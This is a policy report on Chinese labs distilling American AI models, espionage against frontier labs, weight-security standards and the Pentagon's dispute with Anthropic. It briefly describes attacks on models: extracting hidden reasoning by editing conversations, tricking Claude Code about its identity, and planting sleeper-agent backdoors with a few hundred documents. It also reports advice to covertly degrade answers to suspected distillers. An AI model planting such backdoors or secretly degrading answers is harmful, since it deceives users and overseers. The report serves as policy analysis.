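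Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, which it based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It published none of the underlying records. Metadata that leads to a lab's researcher is good evidence that the researcher used Claude, but weaker evidence that the lab used the answers to train a model it released. The case against MiniMax is fuller on this point because Anthropic observed the campaign before MiniMax released the model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

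OpenAI had complained eleven days earlier in a memo to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American research, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported, and of using new methods to disguise its requests. OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had worked on ways around its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, according to a Reuters report carried by The News, a Pakistani newspaper. Google and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies, according to congressional testimony by Mahmood. The accusations are less likely to be mistaken because they come from several developers with separate records, but all of these developers compete with the companies they accuse.

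DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters. DeepSeek's researchers had addressed part of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published their work on R1. They told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but that its base model had been trained on web pages that contained AI-written text. In April, after the White House took up the complaint, China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

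### Larger campaigns, and Claude behind other companies' products

By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about one request per account every 100 seconds. Anthropic also attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same period, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, 3.4 million to Zhipu (Z.AI abroad) in 17 days, and 400,000 to the phone maker Xiaomi in 20 days.

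The increase is too large to dismiss, though better detection may explain part of it. Also, not every exchange became a training example. In one ten-day period, Zhipu sent Claude more than 3 million requests, mostly to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One customer, whom Anthropic judged to be probably connected with the Chinese military, uploaded footage of a single person from surveillance cameras in Chengdu, and that footage went to an American company. DeepSeek relayed a request that contained working passwords for a Russian government database. If Anthropic's account is right, these practices deceived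 Chinese and Russian users as well as Anthropic, and created security risks for China and Russia as well as the United States.

### Washington's response in April and September

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign actors, principally in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that he promised the government would warn American developers, let them coordinate their defenses, help them work out good practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memo set no penalty.

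According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios argued that distillation lets foreign companies release much cheaper models that seem to match American ones "on select benchmarks". This was a more careful claim than some headlines made. He also complained that distillation can remove controls meant to keep a model's answers ideologically neutral, which is more a political aim of the administration than a security one.

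The State Department then sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise distillation with foreign governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, TechRadar reported. Trump was due to visit Beijing in May, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that he was expected to seek economic concessions there. The accusation could give him leverage in those talks, but punishment might have disrupted them.

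On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and estimated that they had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. According to the advisory, Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

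The advisory gives the companies' complaint government backing, but it is only partly independent evidence. For example, Anthropic's February post had already described how MiniMax switched models within 24 hours. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they offered no direct evidence of state direction, so the advisory does not describe a state-sponsored operation.

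Some of the detail is also unreliable. The agencies listed the models they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had already published R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates as printed cannot be right. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released publicly.

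The agencies recommended that developers look for suspicious patterns of use, share their findings with one another and with cloud providers, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A developer might provide shallower reasoning without telling the customer, because a warning would prompt a distiller to switch accounts. SecureWorld notes that a large business customer or someone running benchmarks can look much like a distiller, and that honest customers now have reason to wonder whether they are receiving worse answers than they paid for.

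### Sanctions that the administration held back

The strongest penalty under discussion was the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organizations that generally cannot receive American technology without a license. According to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026), an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms by June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. China had responded to the threat by July, when the state newspaper China Daily published *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) noted that the government had still not listed any developer for distillation as of mid-October.

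Congress was more eager to act. A House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by a wide margin, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The analysis places the bill in a longer American narrative about Chinese theft of intellectual property. In October two representatives introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese AI models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defense bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, or any model substantially derived from theirs. Zhou notes that "derived" includes distillation, so the restriction would also apply to an American product trained on a Chinese model's outputs. Both measures were still proposals in October.

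The government did act on chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19, which restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries. The rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power overseas. It applies whether or not a company has distilled anything, but it also makes distillation less useful, because a lab needs chips to train on the answers it collects.

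Meanwhile the developers strengthened their own defenses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that distillers are harvesting 90 to 99 percent less data. Distillers had made Claude reveal its hidden reasoning by editing the conversation that preceded it, which new API accounts can no longer do. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that such defenses could reduce the need for government intervention.

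### Who pays for distillation and who gains from stopping it

Distillers are often paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning them away, and that the company acknowledged an incentive to do nothing. This is evidence of its sincerity, but turning distillers away also protects a larger income. If a competitor can offer similar answers at a much lower price, Anthropic loses customers who would have stayed for years.

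Under Ding and Dafoe's test of a strategic asset, lost sales are a weak reason for state protection because the developer itself bears them. Harm to others is a stronger reason. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, then gave up and turned to another American developer's model because its safeguards were weaker. One company's defenses can thus shift the copying to another company. A government can help competitors share information about their customers that they would otherwise hesitate to share, although SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not specify who should organize the sharing or what legal protection participants would have.

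The remedies also harm people who never distilled anything. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an AI agent has gone wrong. Bans on Chinese models would remove low-cost competitors from part of the American market, whether the models' quality came from distillation or from their makers' own research. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) identifies low development cost as the advantage now at risk. Buyers, as well as the Chinese companies, would lose some of that advantage.

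### Scraped books and homegrown research

Many programmers found the complaint hypocritical because American developers had trained their own models on websites and books without the authors' consent. Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on books the company had bought was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the dispute within a long debate over "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins".

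The companies' best reply is that the distillers used false identities, stolen payment details and other people's API keys, none of which is needed to read a public web page. That reply supports a charge of fraud better than one of theft. The US Copyright Office holds that text written entirely by an AI has no copyright, so a developer has a weaker claim to its model's answers than a novelist has to a book. A lab that paid under its own name and trained on the answers would still break the terms of service, but its conduct would look much like what American developers did to authors.

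The other dispute is over how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The three American agencies consider distillation the core of that progress. Anthropic made a weaker claim in February, that Chinese advances depend on it "in significant part". Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and this claim helps the company explain why Chinese models improved quickly while the controls were in force.

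DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, the best-known number in this argument. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data, but they supplied no estimate of their own, according to SecureWorld. DeepSeek had stated in its paper that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research, so people who took it for the full cost of the model misread it.

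Computing power matters as well. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, which attributes the gap partly to America's advantage in chips. One would expect a steady delay whether Chinese labs waited for each American release and learned from it or did their own research with fewer chips.

Events in late 2026 provide a rough test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation, because the supply of distilled data fell before the new chip rule took effect. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times. This suggests a real dependence, though the evidence comes from one anonymous source. In the same week, Z.AI released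 GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, and said a new design allowed it to match models with 2 to 3 trillion weights. Moonshot was worried about chips, and expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

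## Protecting model weights and staff from foreign espionage

A spy inside a developer's network or offices, unlike a distiller, could take the whole model, even if the company has not released it. US officials say foreign intelligence services are trying to get in. In two 2026 cases, neither about stolen weights, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI technology for China's benefit, and prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with bugging a conference room.

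### What a spy would take

In testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Andrew Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown's CSET, argued that China had only limited reasons to steal American AI until recently, when leading models became useful for hacking (Lohn, 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public, so foreign governments had no lawful way to test what it could do. Anthropic also held a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws. Anyone who stole that list would have many possible ways to break into systems without needing the model.

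Other unreleased models are attractive targets for similar reasons. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* points to internal models that help with AI research, which a thief could use to build the next generation. The thief could also distill a stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips, which would partly circumvent American export controls. An intruder with enough access could also sabotage a model. Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models that look harmless in tests and misbehave later, and a saboteur might plant such behavior in a model meant for the armed forces.

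Training methods that exist mainly in employees' heads are harder to steal than files. Lohn expects this protection to weaken because companies are writing down more of their working knowledge for AI agents to use, and an intruder can copy what they write.

Lohn also gives reasons why China might hesitate. Its government blocks American AI services, promotes domestic chips and worries about relying on foreign technology. Chinese companies compete largely by offering cheap models that are good enough for many customers. A stolen model could contain hidden triggers, which American researchers have shown they can plant with just 250 documents. These doubts apply less to training methods, since a Chinese lab could use those to build a model it trusts.

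### Ways into a lab

Hackers can look for a flaw in the developer's systems or trick an employee into giving up a password. Lohn describes many AI companies as relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage. But The Cipher Brief's list of recent victims of Chinese operations includes older organizations such as Microsoft, the State Department and American telephone companies.

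Insiders already have access to a developer's buildings and computer systems. Foreign governments can recruit them with money or a prestigious post, as China did through its Thousand Talents program, or pressure them. Lohn cites Operation Fox Hunt, a Chinese campaign to make people living abroad return, as an example of pressure. A researcher who moves to China and uses general skills there has usually broken no law, but taking protected information along is a crime.

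Some infiltrators apply for jobs. The news site Nextgov reported in December 2026 that Amazon, which supplies computing power to frontier developers, had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get hired.

Attackers can also reach AI developers through their suppliers. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, which analyzed traffic on OpenAI's developer website, and had taken the names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers. The attacker did not reach OpenAI's own systems. Some suppliers sell useful material openly. Dagher (2026) writes in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms that build training data also sell it to Chinese labs, and argues that the government could stop these sales under existing law.

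### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that works extensively for the US government. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels (SLs), each based on the kind of attacker it should be able to stop. The resources in the table are RAND's illustrations, and the budgets are upper limits.

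| Level | Attacker that the defenses should usually stop | People, time and budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers in a routine operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
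| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The SL5 attacker has ten times as many people as the SL4 attacker and a hundred times the budget. RAND did not think any company could yet reach SL5, and expected that doing so would require help from national security agencies.

Several of RAND's recommendations are simple in principle. A developer should keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them and pay outsiders to attempt a theft. It can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. A two-terabyte file would take about 33 minutes to copy at one gigabyte per second but 23 days at one megabyte per second, which would give security staff much longer to notice.

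Limiting the speed of data transfers does little to protect training methods, because a valuable method may fit in an email or come up in a meeting. The nonprofit Institute for AI Policy and Strategy therefore asked for federal standards covering algorithms and training data, along with SL4 and SL5 standards for weights, in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025).

### What the developers promise

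Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 is part of the company's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and less targeted state hacking. It was not meant to stop the most capable state attackers or "sophisticated insiders", a group that RAND's SL3 at least partly covers. The controls Anthropic described included limits on how fast data can leave and a requirement that a second person approve certain kinds of access.

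Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers directly to RAND's security levels. Its 2025 version recommended roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help with serious biological or cyber attacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. Outsiders can't tell from these targets which level Google has reached.

The companies wrote these standards themselves and largely judge their own compliance. California's SB 53 does not require an outside security audit. Lohn described the requirements of SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act as generic, and in April 2026 was still urging Congress to insist on assurances that developers can protect their technology.

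The security that the companies themselves promise falls far short of what a leading state could attempt. A developer could meet Anthropic's 2025 standard in full and still lose its weights to the attacker in the last row of the table. The Cipher Brief cites experts who think nobody can defend internet-connected systems against such states with today's commercial security products, and a company that sells access to a model has to connect it to the internet in some way.

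### Linwei Ding and the theft from Google

Linwei Ding worked at Google on software for the data centers where the company trains its AI models. Starting in May 2022, he copied text from internal files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He evaded Google's controls this way for about a year and took more than 1,000 files. Google did not discover the uploads until December 2023.

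Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. He had been secretly working for two Chinese technology companies at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, which under American law requires proof that the thief intended to benefit a foreign government or its agents, or knew that the theft would do so. They do not have to prove that the government ordered the theft. The evidence included Ding's application to a Chinese talent program, in which he wrote that his company's product would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" at an international level, the Department of Justice reported.

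In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison. The case is the best public proof that someone has stolen AI technology from a frontier developer to help a foreign state. The stolen files covered Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. They could help a Chinese company train its own models, and would have stayed valuable longer than the weights of a 2023 model.

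In a separate case, three Silicon Valley engineers face charges of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. Prosecutors allege that they moved confidential data to places including Iran, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Google makes many things besides AI models, so the case is better evidence about the risk from insiders than about theft of AI technology.

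### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder in a conference room used by an OpenAI executive. They charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

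Evidence of a foreign connection came out in arguments about bail. Prosecutors cited Alfozan's frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. Judge Alex Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court and refused to release him, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left for Saudi Arabia that month, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Alfozan later won his release, but by early December the government was asking a judge to send him back to jail, as reported in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

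These allegations suggest a possible sponsor, but they do not show that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked for the recording or received it. A person with powerful contacts in their home country may be a flight risk without acting as an agent for those contacts.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, nevertheless drew a broader conclusion within days of the arrest. He told CNBC on October 16 that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were "realities" and that the case pointed to efforts to overtake or keep pace with American AI. EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026), which reported the interview, noted that prosecutors had filed no espionage charge. Clayton may have seen intelligence that prosecutors could not use in court, but the public has only an accusation of illegal eavesdropping and his interpretation of it.

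### Other breaches, and the NSA's warning

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of AI designs that employees had discussed. OpenAI did not tell the public at the time and reportedly believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. At the end of March 2026 the source code of Anthropic's Claude Code became public, which Anthropic attributed to a mistake in packaging a release rather than to an intruder. Lohn assumes that Chinese experts went through the code and found a routine for corrupting models that try to copy Claude.

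The NSA said in a statement on December 8, 2026, that foreign spies were "actively targeting" AI companies, which can mean anything from a fake job offer to a successful break-in. In the remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the agency does not claim that any spy succeeded. The NSA is well placed to know about such spying and has good reasons to keep details secret. But it was also responding to press reports that it had pushed the labs to pause some cryptography research, and citing the foreign threat let it describe its dealings with them favorably.

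The labs' spending on security staff is some evidence that they take the threat seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from American intelligence agencies to counter state espionage, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The chief executive of Strider, a firm that sells intelligence about such threats, told reporters that foreign states now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

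### Why a careful company may still spend too little

A subsidy could lead a company to adopt security measures that are worth their cost to the country but not to the company. Suppose a $500 million program would cut the risk that a foreign state steals a developer's next model from 20 percent to 10 percent. If the theft would cost the company $3 billion, the program saves it an expected $300 million, so the company declines. If the country as a whole would lose $20 billion, the program is worth $2 billion to the country. A subsidy of slightly more than $200 million would change the company's decision and leave the country about $1.5 billion better off.

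In this example, the company would buy the program if its own loss exceeded $5 billion. Such a loss is quite conceivable for a developer like Anthropic, which spent nearly twice that on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. A theft that let a competitor sell the same model at half the price might cost far more. A developer is more likely to underspend when the thief is an intelligence agency that uses the weights to break into foreign power grids, because the developer may not lose any customers.

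Competition makes the problem worse. If two American developers have equally good models and each faces an independent 20 percent risk, the chance that a foreign state gets at least one model is 36 percent. If only one company adopts the program, the chance falls to 28 percent, so the country gains $1.6 billion instead of $2 billion. If the second company adopts it too, the chance falls to 19 percent and the country gains another $1.8 billion. The first company to spend bears a cost that its rival avoids, and a determined thief may target the rival instead. Google DeepMind's framework likewise states that its own protections reduce the danger to society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

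The weak part of the argument is the claim that $500 million would halve the risk. Neither companies nor governments can measure a 20 percent risk of a theft that may never be discovered. Some security spending does little to reduce risk, and a company that expects a subsidy has a reason to exaggerate both the danger and the cost of reducing it.

### Voluntary help, binding rules and guarded sites

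In November 2026, Feldman and colleagues addressed their eight proposals to the president because they consider the labs' security a government responsibility. Others have proposed quite different arrangements, which the table compares by cost and by what the company would give up.

| Design | Who pays | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary help | Taxpayers pay for intelligence and advice, the company for repairs | Some privacy, if it shares network records |
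| Mandatory standards | The company, and probably its customers | The choice to accept more risk in order to move faster |
| Security as a condition of public support | The company, in return for the support | Public benefits, if its security falls short |
| Security clearances for staff | The government for investigations, the company for delays | Some of its freedom to hire |
| Government facilities | Depends on the lease or contract | Some control over its sites and visitors |

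Voluntary government help is the option closest to current practice. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and The Cipher Brief both want the government to designate AI and advanced computing as critical infrastructure, a status that electricity and banking already have. A lead agency would coordinate assistance, and intelligence agencies would look for foreign operations against developers and brief the developers on secret findings. One model is the Energy Department's CRISP program, in which participating electricity companies place a sensor at the edge of their networks and analysts compare the traffic with classified information about foreign hackers. A voluntary program requires the least of companies, but it does little about underspending on security, since a company can still decide after a warning that the repair is too expensive.

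Lohn would make some protections mandatory. Congress could apply them only to companies above the thresholds in California's law, which have the money to comply. If Congress does not act, he thinks CISA might be able to issue directives to AI developers, as the Transportation Security Administration has done for pipelines and railways. This would go beyond CISA's usual role, since it mostly advises companies and has few powers to command them. Lohn also described the agency as short of staff after layoffs and troubled by uncertain leadership.

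He also proposed that Congress could require AI companies to prove they have good security before granting them the electricity, water, financial guarantees and regulatory relief they want. The cost would fall on companies that ask for public help. This fits the underinvestment argument well, because the public would be paying for protection that mostly benefits the public. The requirement would have less effect on a company rich enough to do without the support.

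Security clearances could cover a few people at a lab or nearly everyone. A handful of cleared security officers can attend classified briefings and then tell colleagues which systems to repair. Requiring a clearance for everyone who works on model weights would turn much of a lab into something like a defense contractor.

Government facilities could likewise mean several things, from private data centers on federal land to secure government laboratories. In January 2025, President Biden issued an order making federal land available for AI data centers, and CNAS (2025) called for faster permits together with stronger security for data centers and high-risk models. A private data center on federal land may have better perimeter security, but the company still runs the computers. Moving training into a secure government laboratory would protect the weights more and give officials a say over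 who enters and what equipment comes in.

### Research speed, foreign staff and government access

Researchers at a frontier lab run many experiments a day and often need to examine a model's internal workings. Their work slows down if each request for the weights needs a second person's approval, or if the most capable models are kept on a network with no outside connection. A government that imposes such rules to preserve a lead of a few months over China could lose part of that lead to the delays. Developers can reduce the delays by restricting access to the weights while letting researchers work freely with smaller models. The NSA promises that its collaboration allows AI companies to develop their technology "at full speed", but that promise would be hard to reconcile with the approval rules and isolated networks required at RAND's higher security levels.

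The harm to foreign-born staff could be greater still. Only American citizens can normally hold a US security clearance. About 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. A broad clearance requirement could therefore exclude many of the people who made American labs successful. Some would probably join foreign competitors and take their knowledge with them. Lohn, who takes Chinese espionage very seriously, wants the United States to admit and keep more foreign researchers, and says that China's recruiters have already benefited from American policies that drove talent away.

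Suspicion based on nationality also has a poor record. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a program against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after several cases against academics failed and critics accused it of bias. Linwei Ding and Alfozan are both foreign citizens, but two cases are too few to justify a rule for thousands of employees. Controls on all employees would catch an American insider too. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers drew that lesson from Alfozan's arrest and called for tighter limits on employees' access to sensitive information.

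A government agency that monitors a lab's network for spies may also see unreleased research and customers' data, and the same government buys the lab's products and may want to restrict them. A narrow agreement could limit what the agency collects and forbid it to use the records for other purposes, but the company would have trouble checking that it complied. Government systems are also not always safer than the labs' own, and an agency that collected security records from all the leading labs would give foreign spies another target. Lohn recalls the theft of federal personnel records, and in November 2026 Nextgov reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified system of the CIA and Clayton's office.

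Companies also have to judge whether advice from an intelligence agency is really optional. When the NSA announced its partnership with the labs, it did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

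## The Pentagon's attempt to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In February 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to drop two restrictions on how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that can exclude a supplier from defense contracts. Two federal courts have since ruled under different laws, one in Anthropic's favor and one against it.

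### The two restrictions

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how the dispute began and sets out facts that neither side contested. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its rules were looser than the commercial version's and allowed users to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

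For a long time the department accepted this. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

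On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each refusal. He told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". Agencies can legally buy some location records from data brokers, for example, and a model could assemble them into profiles of millions of people, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent this kind of surveillance.

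Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and the military's partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

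Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. During the negotiations, he had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Defense Department to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, pointed out that Amazon and Google are both military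 contractors and also supply Anthropic's cloud computing. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have cut Anthropic off from the computers it runs on. (Rozenshtein, a law professor, now works for Anthropic.)

The next day OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work, which it said ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The published wording tied these limits to existing law and department policy, which the government can change. Anthropic's restrictions would still have applied after such a change. If OpenAI's limits had been equally strong, the Pentagon would have accepted the kind of terms for which it punished Anthropic. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

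The formal paperwork came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment on March 2, Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating: "I think we are very close here." A day later, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

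### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its best-known provision lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. The Pentagon routinely uses this power when it buys military equipment. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Other parts of the act let the government fund new production capacity or demand information from industry. Anyone who willfully disobeys a priority order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

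President Biden's 2023 order used the government's power to demand information to make AI developers report their training plans, safety tests and protection of model weights. It did not require them to change a model. Critics still objected that Congress had meant this power for surveys of industrial capacity, not for continuing supervision of a technology.

Hegseth's threat went much further. How much further depends on whether the military was limited only by Anthropic's contract or also by Claude's training. To remove two clauses from the contract, the government would only have had to override Anthropic's terms. But if Claude's training led it to refuse to control a weapon, the government would have needed Anthropic to train a different model.

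Lawyers have several grounds for doubting that the act reaches that far. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can generally reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is a regular term and that an unrestricted Claude is a product it has never sold. It could also argue that training a model to behave in a certain way is expression, which the First Amendment protects from government dictation. In arguing against the supply-chain designation, Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a February 2026 tariff case in which the Supreme Court refused to find a sweeping new power in an old emergency law. That decision would also have counted against a novel use of the 1950 act.

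The government could have pointed out that the Defense Production Act allows the president to allocate services on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. It could also have cited Trump's use of the act in 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators, which the carmaker had not made before. But General Motors was already preparing to produce them and had no objection to the product. No court has had to settle the question for AI, because Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead.

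### Why there were two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress wrote the first, section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 because it was concerned that a globalized computer industry had left military systems open to attack. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), followed worries about foreign companies such as Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE. Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one earlier public use of either law, a 2025 order that kept Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, out of intelligence agencies' contracts.

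| | Section 3252 | FASCSA, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts it covers | The Pentagon's national security systems | An agency's purchases of information technology |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
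| Notice to the company | None required | Usually 30 days to respond, but an agency can act first in urgent cases |
| Where a challenge begins | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |

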